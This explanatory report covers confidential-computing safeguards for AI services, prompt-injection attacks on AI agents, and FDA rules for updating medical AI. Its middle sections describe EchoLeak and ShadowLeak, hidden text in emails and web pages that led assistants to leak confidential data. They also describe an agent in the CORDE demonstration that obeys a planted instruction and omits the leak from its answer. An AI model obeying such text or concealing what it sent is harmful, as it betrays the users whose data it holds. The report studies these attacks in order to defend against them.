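A phone doesn't need to download the whole transparency log to check one release. The log can arrange its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, and send a short proof. Suppose it has four releases, A, B, C and D. It hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root R, remains:

h_A = H(A), h_B = H(B), h_C = H(C), h_D = H(D)

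h_AB = H(h_A ‖ h_B), h_CD = H(h_C ‖ h_D)

R = H(h_AB ‖ h_CD)

If a server attests to running release C, the phone can compute h_C itself. The log supplies h_D and h_AB. The phone combines h_C with h_D to get h_CD, then combines h_AB with h_CD. If the result equals the root that the log has signed, C is in the log. An altered release would produce a different h_C and therefore a different root. The proof needs two hashes for four releases and only 20 for a million.

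The tree also reveals changes to earlier entries. If Apple adds a fifth release, E, the new root is H(R ‖ h_E). Anyone who saved R can check that the new root was computed from it, which means the first four entries are unchanged.

A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, or show someone an old version. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) calls these attacks "split view" and "rollback". An ordinary transparency log relies on someone other than the operator to detect them, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare roots.

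### What happens when Apple ships an update

Apple first builds and signs the new software and adds its measurement to the log. The servers then restart with the new version, and the restart erases the old disk keys. After restarting, the servers produce new attestations, which phones accept because the new measurement is in the log. If an engineer installed an urgent fix on some servers without adding its measurement to the log, phones would not send those servers any data.

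Apple promised to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant software updates are available, if that is sooner. A release can therefore handle requests before any outsider has examined it. If Apple logged a bad release on 1 March, researchers might not receive it until 30 May, and by then it could have exposed three months of requests. The log would not prevent this, but it discourages secret changes because Apple could not give researchers a cleaned-up copy without its hash failing to match the log.

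A release also can't be deleted from the log after a flaw is found, so phones need a separate rule for rejecting old versions. Otherwise, an attacker could run the flawed release and still pass the check. If an attacker took over Apple's release pipeline, as happened to LiteLLM, the log would list the malicious release like any other.

Researchers can run PCC's software on a Mac in a virtual environment that Apple provides. According to SecurityWeek, Apple has also published the source code of some important parts, including those that check attestations and filter logs, and pays $50,000 to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

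### When approved software has a flaw

This outside scrutiny led to the discovery of a flaw in PCC in 2026. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj described the flaw, for which Apple paid $150,000. It was a path traversal, in which a program accepts a file name that leads outside the folder it is supposed to use. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* (2026, in French) explains that an error in a start-up check let Selmanaj write files to a server with the highest privileges. Selmanaj could then divert data linked to the server's AI requests to another machine.

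Attestation can't expose a flaw like this. The server's measurement matches the log because the flaw is part of the software Apple approved. The phone can verify which code started, but someone has to read that code to find out what it does. As Shiina and colleagues point out, running a program in a protected environment doesn't stop it from sending data over the network. A server's attestation could be accurate even if its program forwarded every request to an advertiser.

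Attestation also can't show whether the model will misread the hospital letter. Privacy makes such mistakes harder to find, because Apple can't keep a sample of real requests and check the answers. Apple has to rely more on tests before release and on user reports.

### What changed in June 2026

Apple built its newest models with Google, using technology behind Google's Gemini models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use by AI agents, would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), called the design an engineering solution to "a business dependency problem". Apple's own Private Cloud Compute servers still run alongside those in Google Cloud.

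The new servers combine three technologies. Intel TDX isolates a virtual machine (a simulated computer within a real one) and encrypts its memory so that the software managing the real computer can't read it. NVIDIA Confidential Computing extends this protection to the GPU. Google's Titan chip helps ensure that the machine starts with the right software, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

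| | Apple's data centres | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Apple | Google |
| Chips that run the model | Apple silicon | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs |
| Hardware behind the attestation | Apple's Secure Enclave | Chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google |
| Who approves PCC software | Apple | Apple |
| Access for researchers | Published software, a virtual environment and some source code | Published software, open-source host software and, through Apple's bounty programme, live research servers |

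The five requirements are the same, and Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. But Apple now has to rely on other companies' chips to report accurately what is running. Apple added three safeguards.

First, standard confidential computing treats the host as untrusted and tries to protect the virtual machine from it. Apple also measures and publishes the host software, because someone who controls the host might learn secrets indirectly, for example from the timing of operations.

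Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. A root of trust is the hardware key on which a chain of attestations depends. If V₁ and V₂ are the checks based on two vendors' keys, the component passes only if

V₁ = true and V₂ = true

A thief who can forge Intel's attestations, for instance, would still have to get past the other vendor's check.

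Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in PCC. A genuine Intel processor outside PCC might produce a valid attestation, but it would not be in the ledger.

### Attacks through the memory slots

In 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed why a valid hardware attestation may not be enough. The researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack also required physical access to the server and a modified kernel, the core of the operating system.

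The recorded data was encrypted, but deterministically, so the same data at the same memory address always looked the same. An observer who knows what an encrypted zero looks like can recognise it whenever it reappears. Chuang and colleagues used such repetitions to recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. The key let them sign false attestations for computers with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of AMD's newest server processors.

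This weakness was a side effect of protecting more memory. Intel's older design for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption, but it could protect only 512 MB. The server design raised the limit to 1 TB.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, as SecurityWeek explains, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. Schneier (2025) says in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail takes three minutes.

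Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks out of scope, so customers must trust whoever guards the building. Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption of its current processors with an update. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a company that uses servers in a well-guarded data centre, but it undermines services that promise protection from the operator. Chuang and colleagues broke several such services, including blockchain services in which strangers supply the machines.

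They did not attack PCC, and its original servers use neither Intel nor AMD processors. The Google Cloud servers use Intel TDX, so Apple's other defences matter there. The hardware ledger resembles a remedy suggested by Chuang and colleagues, a list of approved processors in secure locations. Measuring the host should also help, because a modified kernel would have a different hash. An attacker who compromised one server still could not direct a chosen person's requests to it.

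Two roots of trust, like LiteLLM's two approvers, help only if they fail independently. Chuang and colleagues broke the Intel attestation that was supposed to tie the GPU to its host. They then passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own, so one attack defeated both checks. A combination of Intel and Titan might have withstood this attack, but Apple did not specify in its announcement which vendors' keys it pairs for which component.

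Someone with lasting physical access to a server listed in Apple's ledger remains the most serious threat. Sandhu asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. Google can't hand over user requests that its staff can't read, but it controls physical access to the data centre. Users have some say in where their data goes, as MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported in July that Apple had added a request for consent.

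### What outsiders still can't confirm

Apple said in June that the Google Cloud servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. It did not say which protections were missing at the start. When a phone finds approved software in the log, that doesn't show whether Apple has postponed one of them.

flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post from the same month, objects that outsiders can't rebuild PCC's programs from source code and check that the result matches what runs on the servers. This is a real gap, but not as large as the post suggests. Researchers can examine the finished programs that Apple publishes, and phones check the hashes of those programs. Reading finished programs takes much more work than reading source code, however, so flaws are more likely to go unnoticed.

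The post also cites an audit by the security company Trail of Bits of WhatsApp's private AI system. The auditors found eight serious ways to pass attestation even though the measurement was incomplete. For example, if a measurement leaves out a settings file, someone can change that file without changing the hash. Trail of Bits attributed such problems to how WhatsApp built and deployed its system, not to the hardware. Apple says that PCC's measurements include all code, and researchers can test this claim on the published software.

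Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) summarises a scale for comparing such services, proposed by Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering. At level 0, customers rely on the provider's policies. Level 1 adds isolated servers that auditors can check, level 2 adds public verification and protection against targeting, and level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware. Apple designed the scale around its own system, so it isn't a neutral ranking, but it does show that a contract alone proves little. For example, a promise by the insurer's language model provider to delete medical reports after answering is a level 0 protection.

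The insurer can't run its claims assistant on PCC, which serves Apple's own features. But InfoQ reports that Google has released open-source tools that let any customer encrypt the prompts sent to a protected server and the answers sent back. To get the benefits of PCC's design, the insurer would also need a public log, a list of approved hardware and people to inspect each release.

### Google's service gains a memory

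Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own TPU chips and protects other parts of the system with AMD's technology. In its first version, the service discarded a user's data at the end of each session. It also used outside relays and anonymous tokens to hide who sent each request.

Outsiders could verify less of Google's Private AI Compute than of PCC. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that Google published hashes of its server programs but checked attestations between its servers against internal reference values. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence but did not yet do so. Outsiders can't tell what a program does from its hash unless they also have a copy of the program.

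The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on an independent review, including 15 on writing the public summary. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the reviewers found a timing weakness in the relay that could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would hide the signal.

In September 2026, Google announced that it would give Private AI Compute a lasting memory. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the planned design. Google will store each user's information in an encrypted database, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the model needs the information, the device will open an encrypted channel to a protected server, which will temporarily decrypt the data, answer the request, save any new context and encrypt everything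 again. A user could then start a task on smart glasses and continue it on a laptop, although Google presented this as a possibility, not a finished feature.

Google also published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another independent audit. Devices will be able to check the software before they send personal data. These changes bring the service closer to PCC's level of transparency, but the service is giving up statelessness at the same time.

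Memory makes a single failure more damaging. Suppose someone has made ten requests a day for two years. An attacker who controls the server during one session of a stateless service gets that session's data. If the service has memory, the attacker might also get context from 7,300 earlier requests. Encryption protects the database at rest, but the server has to decrypt any data it uses.

Memory also makes updates riskier. In a stateless system, a flawed release can expose only the requests that users send while it runs, but in a system with memory it can also expose information they stored under an earlier, sound release. The device's software check therefore protects both the new request and everything the user has stored. Each additional device that holds the keys is also another place a thief could steal them from.

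### Recording what leaves a protected server

An AI agent often has to send information out while it works. If it searches the web for a treatment named in the hospital letter, the search engine receives the name of the treatment. Deleting the letter afterwards doesn't change that. Providers may also want some information for safety monitoring or for investigating faults.

Shiina and colleagues proposed a rule for such cases called "Confine or Declare". User data stays in the protected environment by default. If the service needs to send any of it out, it must first record the exact content, the recipient and the reason where the user can read them. The same rule applies to summaries, search terms and anything else derived from the user's data.

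They demonstrated the rule in a system called CORDE. In their example, a user tells an agent a secret and asks it not to share it. Later, the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to a certain address, and the agent obeys. Its answer mentions only the opening hours. CORDE doesn't prevent the leak, but it makes the agent's software follow three steps:

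1. The software sends the planned message to a ledger in a separate protected environment.
2. The ledger adds the record permanently and confirms it.
3. Only then does the software send the message to the outside address.

The user can check the ledger afterwards and find the secret in the outgoing message. In the demonstration, the user then asks the provider to investigate. A second agent examines the saved conversation inside the protected environment and reports the cause without revealing the secret to the provider's staff.

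The provider might try to record the leak in one ledger and show the user another. Both ledgers could run the approved software and pass attestation. CORDE therefore gives each ledger its own key, which never leaves that ledger. Before sending any data, the user's device checks which ledger key the AI service will use. It later accepts only records signed with that key or with another key that the first one certifies.

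Recording every message made the work take only 0.44% longer on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which agents make frequent calls to outside services. Reading the records may be harder. If the insurer's assistant handled 1,000 claims a week and made 20 outside calls for each, it would produce 20,000 records a week. Staff could not read them all, but software could flag any message to an unfamiliar recipient.

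CORDE also assumes that the provider will avoid misconduct that leaves visible evidence. A provider willing to take that risk could record an encrypted message that only it can read, and the user would see that a message had left but not what it contained. The system also relies on hardware protection, so an attacker who could forge attestations, as Chuang and colleagues did, could present a false service that records nothing. Even an accurate, complete record can't undo a leak, so an agent also needs a check that can block a message before it leaves.

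## EchoLeak and permission checks for AI workflows

Private Cloud Compute protects data on its way to a model, but text from a stranger can still influence what an office assistant does with the data it is allowed to read. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. An attacker could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything.

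### How useful features combined into a leak

Copilot answers a question by searching the emails and files that the employee may open, then adding relevant passages to the model's input. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the leak to a combination of three ordinary features:

- Copilot could read email from outside the company.
- It could also search internal files and messages.
- The program that displayed its answers could fetch content from the internet by itself.

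The attacker's email contained instructions that looked like normal business text. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, its search could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The model might then follow the instructions and put confidential details into its answer, in a form that caused the display program to send them to an outside server.

Microsoft had a filter for suspicious incoming text, another for links in answers, and a list of sites from which the program could load content. Aim Security got past all three. Each defense checked one step, and none tracked the confidential data from the internal file to the outside server.

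Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included removing some links and images from incoming messages and, reportedly, adding options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, a measure of what an attacker could have done, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

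The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that arose when users connected it to Gmail. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the leak in its own network records. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

### A new connection can matter more than a new model

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) calls the underlying pattern the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. By then, researchers had found related leaks in about a dozen products.

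An owner can estimate the exposure by multiplying:

possible routes = untrusted sources × private data stores × ways out

Suppose the insurer's claims assistant reads customers' emails, can search three private stores (claims, policies and medical reports), and can send data out through letters and web searches. That makes 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 routes. Without any change to the models, adding repair-shop reports as a second untrusted source doubles the number to 12, and then adding a third way out, such as a messaging tool, raises it to 18.

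The usual advice is least privilege, which means giving each tool only the access its task requires. If the assistant doesn't need medical reports, removing them cuts the 18 routes to 12. Least privilege also limits the damage from stolen credentials, as the over-broad token in the LiteLLM attack showed. But an assistant that answers customers' emails using data from their claims needs all three parts of Willison's pattern at once.

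Training a model to ignore malicious instructions helps but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. Ordinary language has no such structure, and a model reads its instructions and the documents in one stream of tokens.

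Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who knew the defence they faced broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. They also quote Anthropic's results on programming tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. An attacker who can send many emails can therefore overcome a defence that usually works.

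### Labels and a rule outside the model

Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises designers to assume that an attacker or a model's mistake can trigger anything the agent could do for its user. Information-flow control works under this assumption by labeling data, tracking the labels as the agent runs, and using ordinary software to decide whether each action may proceed.

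Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system at Microsoft, called FIDES. Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, z takes the stricter label in both respects:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

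z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

The software then checks two conditions. For an important action, such as a payment, the agent must have decided using only trusted data. For an action that sends data out, every recipient must be allowed to read that data. When a tool sends data, an owner can require both conditions or accept either one.

Suppose Ana, who runs the insurer's payroll, uses an assistant that can send email. The payroll file is trusted, and only Ana and her manager Ben may read it. An email from a supplier is untrusted, and only Ana and the supplier may read it. If the assistant reads both, anything it writes afterwards is untrusted, and only Ana may read it.

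| What the assistant has read | Email it tries to send | Trusted data only? | Recipient may read it? | Result if either is enough | Result if both are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll file | Salary totals to Ben | Yes | Yes | Sent | Sent |
| Payroll file | Salary totals to an outside auditor, at Ana's request | Yes | No | Sent | Blocked |
| Supplier's email and payroll file | Salaries to the supplier, following hidden text in the email | No | No | Blocked | Blocked |
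| Supplier's email and payroll file | Salary totals to Ben, at Ana's request | No | No | Blocked | Blocked |

The third row is the attack, and the rule stops it even if the hidden text has completely fooled the model. In the second row, Ana can deliberately share the file because the rule accepts either condition, and no outsider could have influenced the assistant. The last row is a harmless request that fails only because the assistant read the supplier's email first.

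FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the work. It stores the supplier's email in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name. The model can still tell a tool to forward the contents, but it never reads them, so its context stays trusted and Ben gets his totals. If Ana wants a summary of the email, a second model without tools reads the email and stores the summary in another variable. That model can also give the planner a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. The attacker can then influence the plan through that answer but can't insert a new instruction.

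These measures don't ensure that the summary is accurate. A supplier's hidden text could still cause the second model to leave something out, and an employee might act on the incomplete summary. FIDES also doesn't prevent an observer from inferring information from the agent's choices. If the assistant contacts a public website only when someone earns more than €100,000, the website's owner may learn something about salaries without receiving any payroll data.

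EchoLeak also shows why the owner has to list every way data can leave the system. The data left when an answer was displayed, so a check on the send-mail tool alone would have missed it. In their tests, Costa and colleagues checked only tool calls and treated answers to the user as harmless, though they say that a system can check answers too.

### What FIDES blocked, and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired the tasks with attacks designed with knowledge of the agent's tools. They also ran the tasks without attacks to measure how much FIDES hindered the agent's ordinary work.

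| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without the checks, FIDES allowed 21 attacks, so hiding data was not enough to stop them all. The counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues concluded AgentDojo had misclassified, such as attempts that the rules had blocked. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES when the checks were on.

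The zero result depends on how the team assigned labels. If an AgentDojo attack used a field, such as the body of an email, the team labelled that field untrusted everywhere. This gives a clean test of the enforcement, but a company doesn't have a list of the places future attackers will use.

Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. The rules blocked these tasks by design, because a genuine bill and an attacker's bill are both outside text requesting payment. Other tasks failed because the model mishandled variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

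Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that developers can add FIDES to their own agents through the company's Agent Framework.

### Signed steps in a workflow

Labels record what influenced an action, but in a workflow with many agents and tools, the receiving tool must also check who sent a request and whether anyone changed it. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) proposes a system for these checks. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, a company in this field, and Rao works at ROOST.

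The system checks requests at four boundaries: the prompts that instruct a model, the tools it uses, the data it retrieves, and the context it keeps from earlier steps. Each agent and tool has its own key. A caller signs its request together with the name of the policy that governs it:

signature = Sign(K, arguments ‖ policy)

K is the caller's key. Before acting, the receiver verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has replaced the policy, and checks whether the policy allows the request. After finishing the step, the receiver signs the result, and a later step can require that signature. For example, the insurer's payment tool could refuse any claim without a signed record that the fraud check took place.

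If several policies apply, the strictest terms of each one count:

allowed = allowed₁ ∩ allowed₂

denied = denied₁ ∪ denied₂

If the company allows automatic payments up to €500 and the claims department sets its own limit at €300, the tool pays at most €300. A new department policy can only tighten the company's rules. Rajagopalan and Rao measured less than a millisecond of delay for a local tool call when the owner hasn't added a check by another language model.

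They write that an attacker would have to break the cryptography, but that is true only of attacks such as forging or altering a request. An assistant that follows a malicious email still signs its requests with its own valid key, so only a suitable policy rule can stop them. In one test, an agent received hidden instructions to steal passwords, and the system blocked it because a policy denied access to files with "credential" in their path. Ana's assistant has a legitimate reason to open the payroll file and to send email, so a policy that lists only permitted files and tools would allow the attack. The insurer would also need a rule about recipients, or labels like those in FIDES.

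### What 174 test cases can show

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system blocked every attack and no legitimate request in 174 test cases (100% recall and no false positives). They produced the cases by repeating 18 variants of 11 attack patterns across different agent frameworks and settings, almost ten times each on average.

If all 174 cases had been independent attacks, drawn at random from those a company will face, a perfect score would put the true miss rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. With 18 independent attacks, the limit would be about 15%. Even that limit is too low, because Rajagopalan and Rao didn't sample the attacks at random but chose both the attacks and the policies that had to stop them.

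The result does support the narrower claim that the same policy works the same way across the frameworks Rajagopalan and Rao tested, which is useful to a company whose agents run on several frameworks. It doesn't show that an ordinary administrator would write the right policies, or that those policies would leave normal work undisturbed. Rajagopalan and Rao leave production workloads to a companion paper.

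Narisetty and colleagues make the broader criticism that most systems in this field have been tested only against fixed sets of attacks. The twelve broken defences earned their good scores on the same kind of test. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes and updates that list, so they disguised malicious requests as routine steps to get the model to widen the permissions.

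Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds agent-security tools, call this a small test of one defence on a weak model. They also suspect that the disguise made the attack less persuasive to the agent. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) say in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that permission systems such as Progent are hard to compare because they lack shared formal definitions.

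### Who assigns the labels

Even a perfect label check can approve an attack if the label is wrong. Narisetty and colleagues consider labeling the least developed part of such systems. Most systems treat everything the user types as trusted, including any paragraph Ana might paste into her request from the supplier's email. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that FIDES, as released, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

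Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's messages, the model and the tool descriptions can be trusted. A poisoned chat template, which adds its instruction inside the model file, would break these assumptions.

Newer systems automate more of the labelling. *Flowsh*, by Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), describes a system that does this for agents that use a shell, the command line for running programs and opening files. Nobody can reliably predict everything a shell command will do, so the system runs each command in an isolated area and records which files it opens and which websites it contacts. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and passed the check. It checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can take back data once a server has received it.

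FLOWSH attaches the resulting label to every file the command writes. If the insurer's agent saves a repair-shop report as a new document, that document stays untrusted in later conversations. *SPA* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that remember earlier requests, since a stored instruction might take effect in a later task.

Someone still has to label the original sources. In Kim and colleagues' example settings, an unlabelled file counts as untrusted and only the user may read it, so forgetting a label causes an unnecessary block instead of a leak. The labels are also coarse. A site like GitHub gets one label for all its content, even though thousands of people write it.

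### How much useful work the rules block

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of FIDES's designers, argues that it is unfair to judge label checks by the low completion rates in the FIDES tests. Many real agents already ask a person before every important action. Label checks let the agent skip the question whenever the rules show that an action is safe, so it interrupts people less often.

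The PRUDENTIA agent takes the rules into account when it plans. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every important action. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to declare a whole document trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten, but if one task is malicious, a careless "yes" approves it too.

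Users are likely to become careless when they are often asked for permission. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission requests in Claude Code and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. They compared FLOWSH with three sandboxes, which use fixed lists to restrict an agent's access. They ran GPT-6.2 Sol, a current model, three times on each of 17 office tasks. In the attack tests, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the malicious text.

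| Defence | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Successful attacks without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

This is the strongest of these results because the zero doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. With a person available, FLOWSH completed nearly as many tasks as the lax sandbox while prompting the user less than a fifth as often. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first question the user saw was about the attack itself, so the user had not already clicked through harmless requests. However, the simulated user never made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues have not tested whether real people decide better with the information FLOWSH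 gives them. They also chose the tasks and set each task's file labels.

Without approvals, FLOWSH completed all 24 runs that involved only trusted data or only public data, but just 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted text with confidential data, the combination that made EchoLeak possible. The insurer could therefore let an agent work alone on internal reports or public research, and keep a person involved when it answers customers' emails using the customers' files. FLOWSH also made the office tasks take about a quarter longer.

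### Policies that age

A policy describes the tools, data and people that existed when someone wrote it. If Ben moves from payroll to sales and stays on the file's list of readers, the check will keep approving emails that he should no longer receive. An old policy may also omit a new tool. In Authenticated Workflows, a missing policy adds no restriction, so only the more general policies already in place limit that tool.

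A company with 1,000 employees and 50 tools might need 50,000 separate rules if it wrote one for each pair. In Rajagopalan and Rao's system, employees instead inherit policies from their team, department and company. Rajagopalan and Rao put the number of policies at roughly log M + N for M users and N resources, which would be about 3 + 50 with groups of ten. But the logarithm gives the number of levels in the organisation, and there are more groups than levels. With teams of ten and ten teams in each department, the company has 111 groups, including the company itself, and each may need its own policy. Adding the 50 for tools gives 161, still far fewer than 50,000.

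Having fewer policies also makes each one broader. Suppose a rule lets the claims assistant read everything in the claims folder. If a colleague later creates a subfolder there for medical reports, the assistant can read them immediately, although nobody decided that it should. Inheriting permissions saves administrators from writing a new rule, but it can also mean that nobody considers the risk.

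The insurer can restore that moment by treating each new tool, data source or outbound route as a release. The assistant's power to edit bank details would stay off until someone recorded who may use it and which data may influence it. Staff could plant a harmless instruction in a test repair-shop report and confirm that the assistant can't act on it through any tool or displayed answer. They should repeat the test whenever they add a connection, because it may combine with an old permission. Each permission can also have an end date, so that a tool loses its access even if nobody remembers to remove it.

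## How the FDA and the EU regulate AI systems that change after approval

The makers of some AI products have to satisfy a regulator as well as their own rules for releases. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out that regulators designed approval for a "frozen artifact", whereas some medical AI is meant to keep changing. Requiring a new approval for every retraining could leave hospitals with an outdated model, but requiring none would soon make the original approval poor evidence about the model in use. To address this, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union both let manufacturers plan some changes in advance.

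### The American plan for future changes

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. It generally needs one for any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts:

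- **Description of modifications:** what will change, how often, whether staff or software will make the change, and whether every device will get the same version.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked beneficial.

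The current edition (2025) of this guidance has the same title, and National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates it to 18 August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. If a manufacturer makes a significant change outside its plan, it will probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one can be illegal.

The 2024 edition illustrates the limits with invented devices:

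| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting a crisis before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Running on more phones whose cameras meet set standards | Using heat images, or giving results directly to patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for a particular group of patients | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
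| Feeding-tube software | Finding more misplaced tubes on X-rays | Also looking for collapsed lungs |

In the ventilator example, the plan allowed the retraining, but the manufacturer could not use the agreed reference standard, the method for establishing the right answer. The FDA had authorised the change only if it was tested against that standard.

If a new version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for rolling back an update.

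### Two possible updates to one device

Fibresolve, made by the American company Imvaria, examines CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It labels a scan "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider the result alongside other evidence. The FDA authorised the device in 2024. In a letter of 7 November 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that lets Imvaria change the model's architecture, use new training data and add inputs such as age and lung-function tests, as long as the CT scan remains an input.

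Imvaria used this plan to develop version 2. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these are missing, the software falls back on version 1. The research team, which includes Imvaria's chief executive, tested both versions on the same 300 patients.

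| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: patients with IPF whom it flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Specificity: other patients whom it did not flag | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. Chance could explain such a small difference, but the plan did not require an improvement. It required evidence that the new version was not much worse:

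lower confidence limit of (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) > −10 percentage points

The same rule applied to specificity. The lower limits were −1.2 points for sensitivity and −0.5 for specificity, so version 2 passed both tests.

This margin is generous enough that a version that found four fewer of the 83 patients, with no other differences, would also have passed this comparison. That version would probably have failed a separate test, which required sensitivity to be clearly above 30%.

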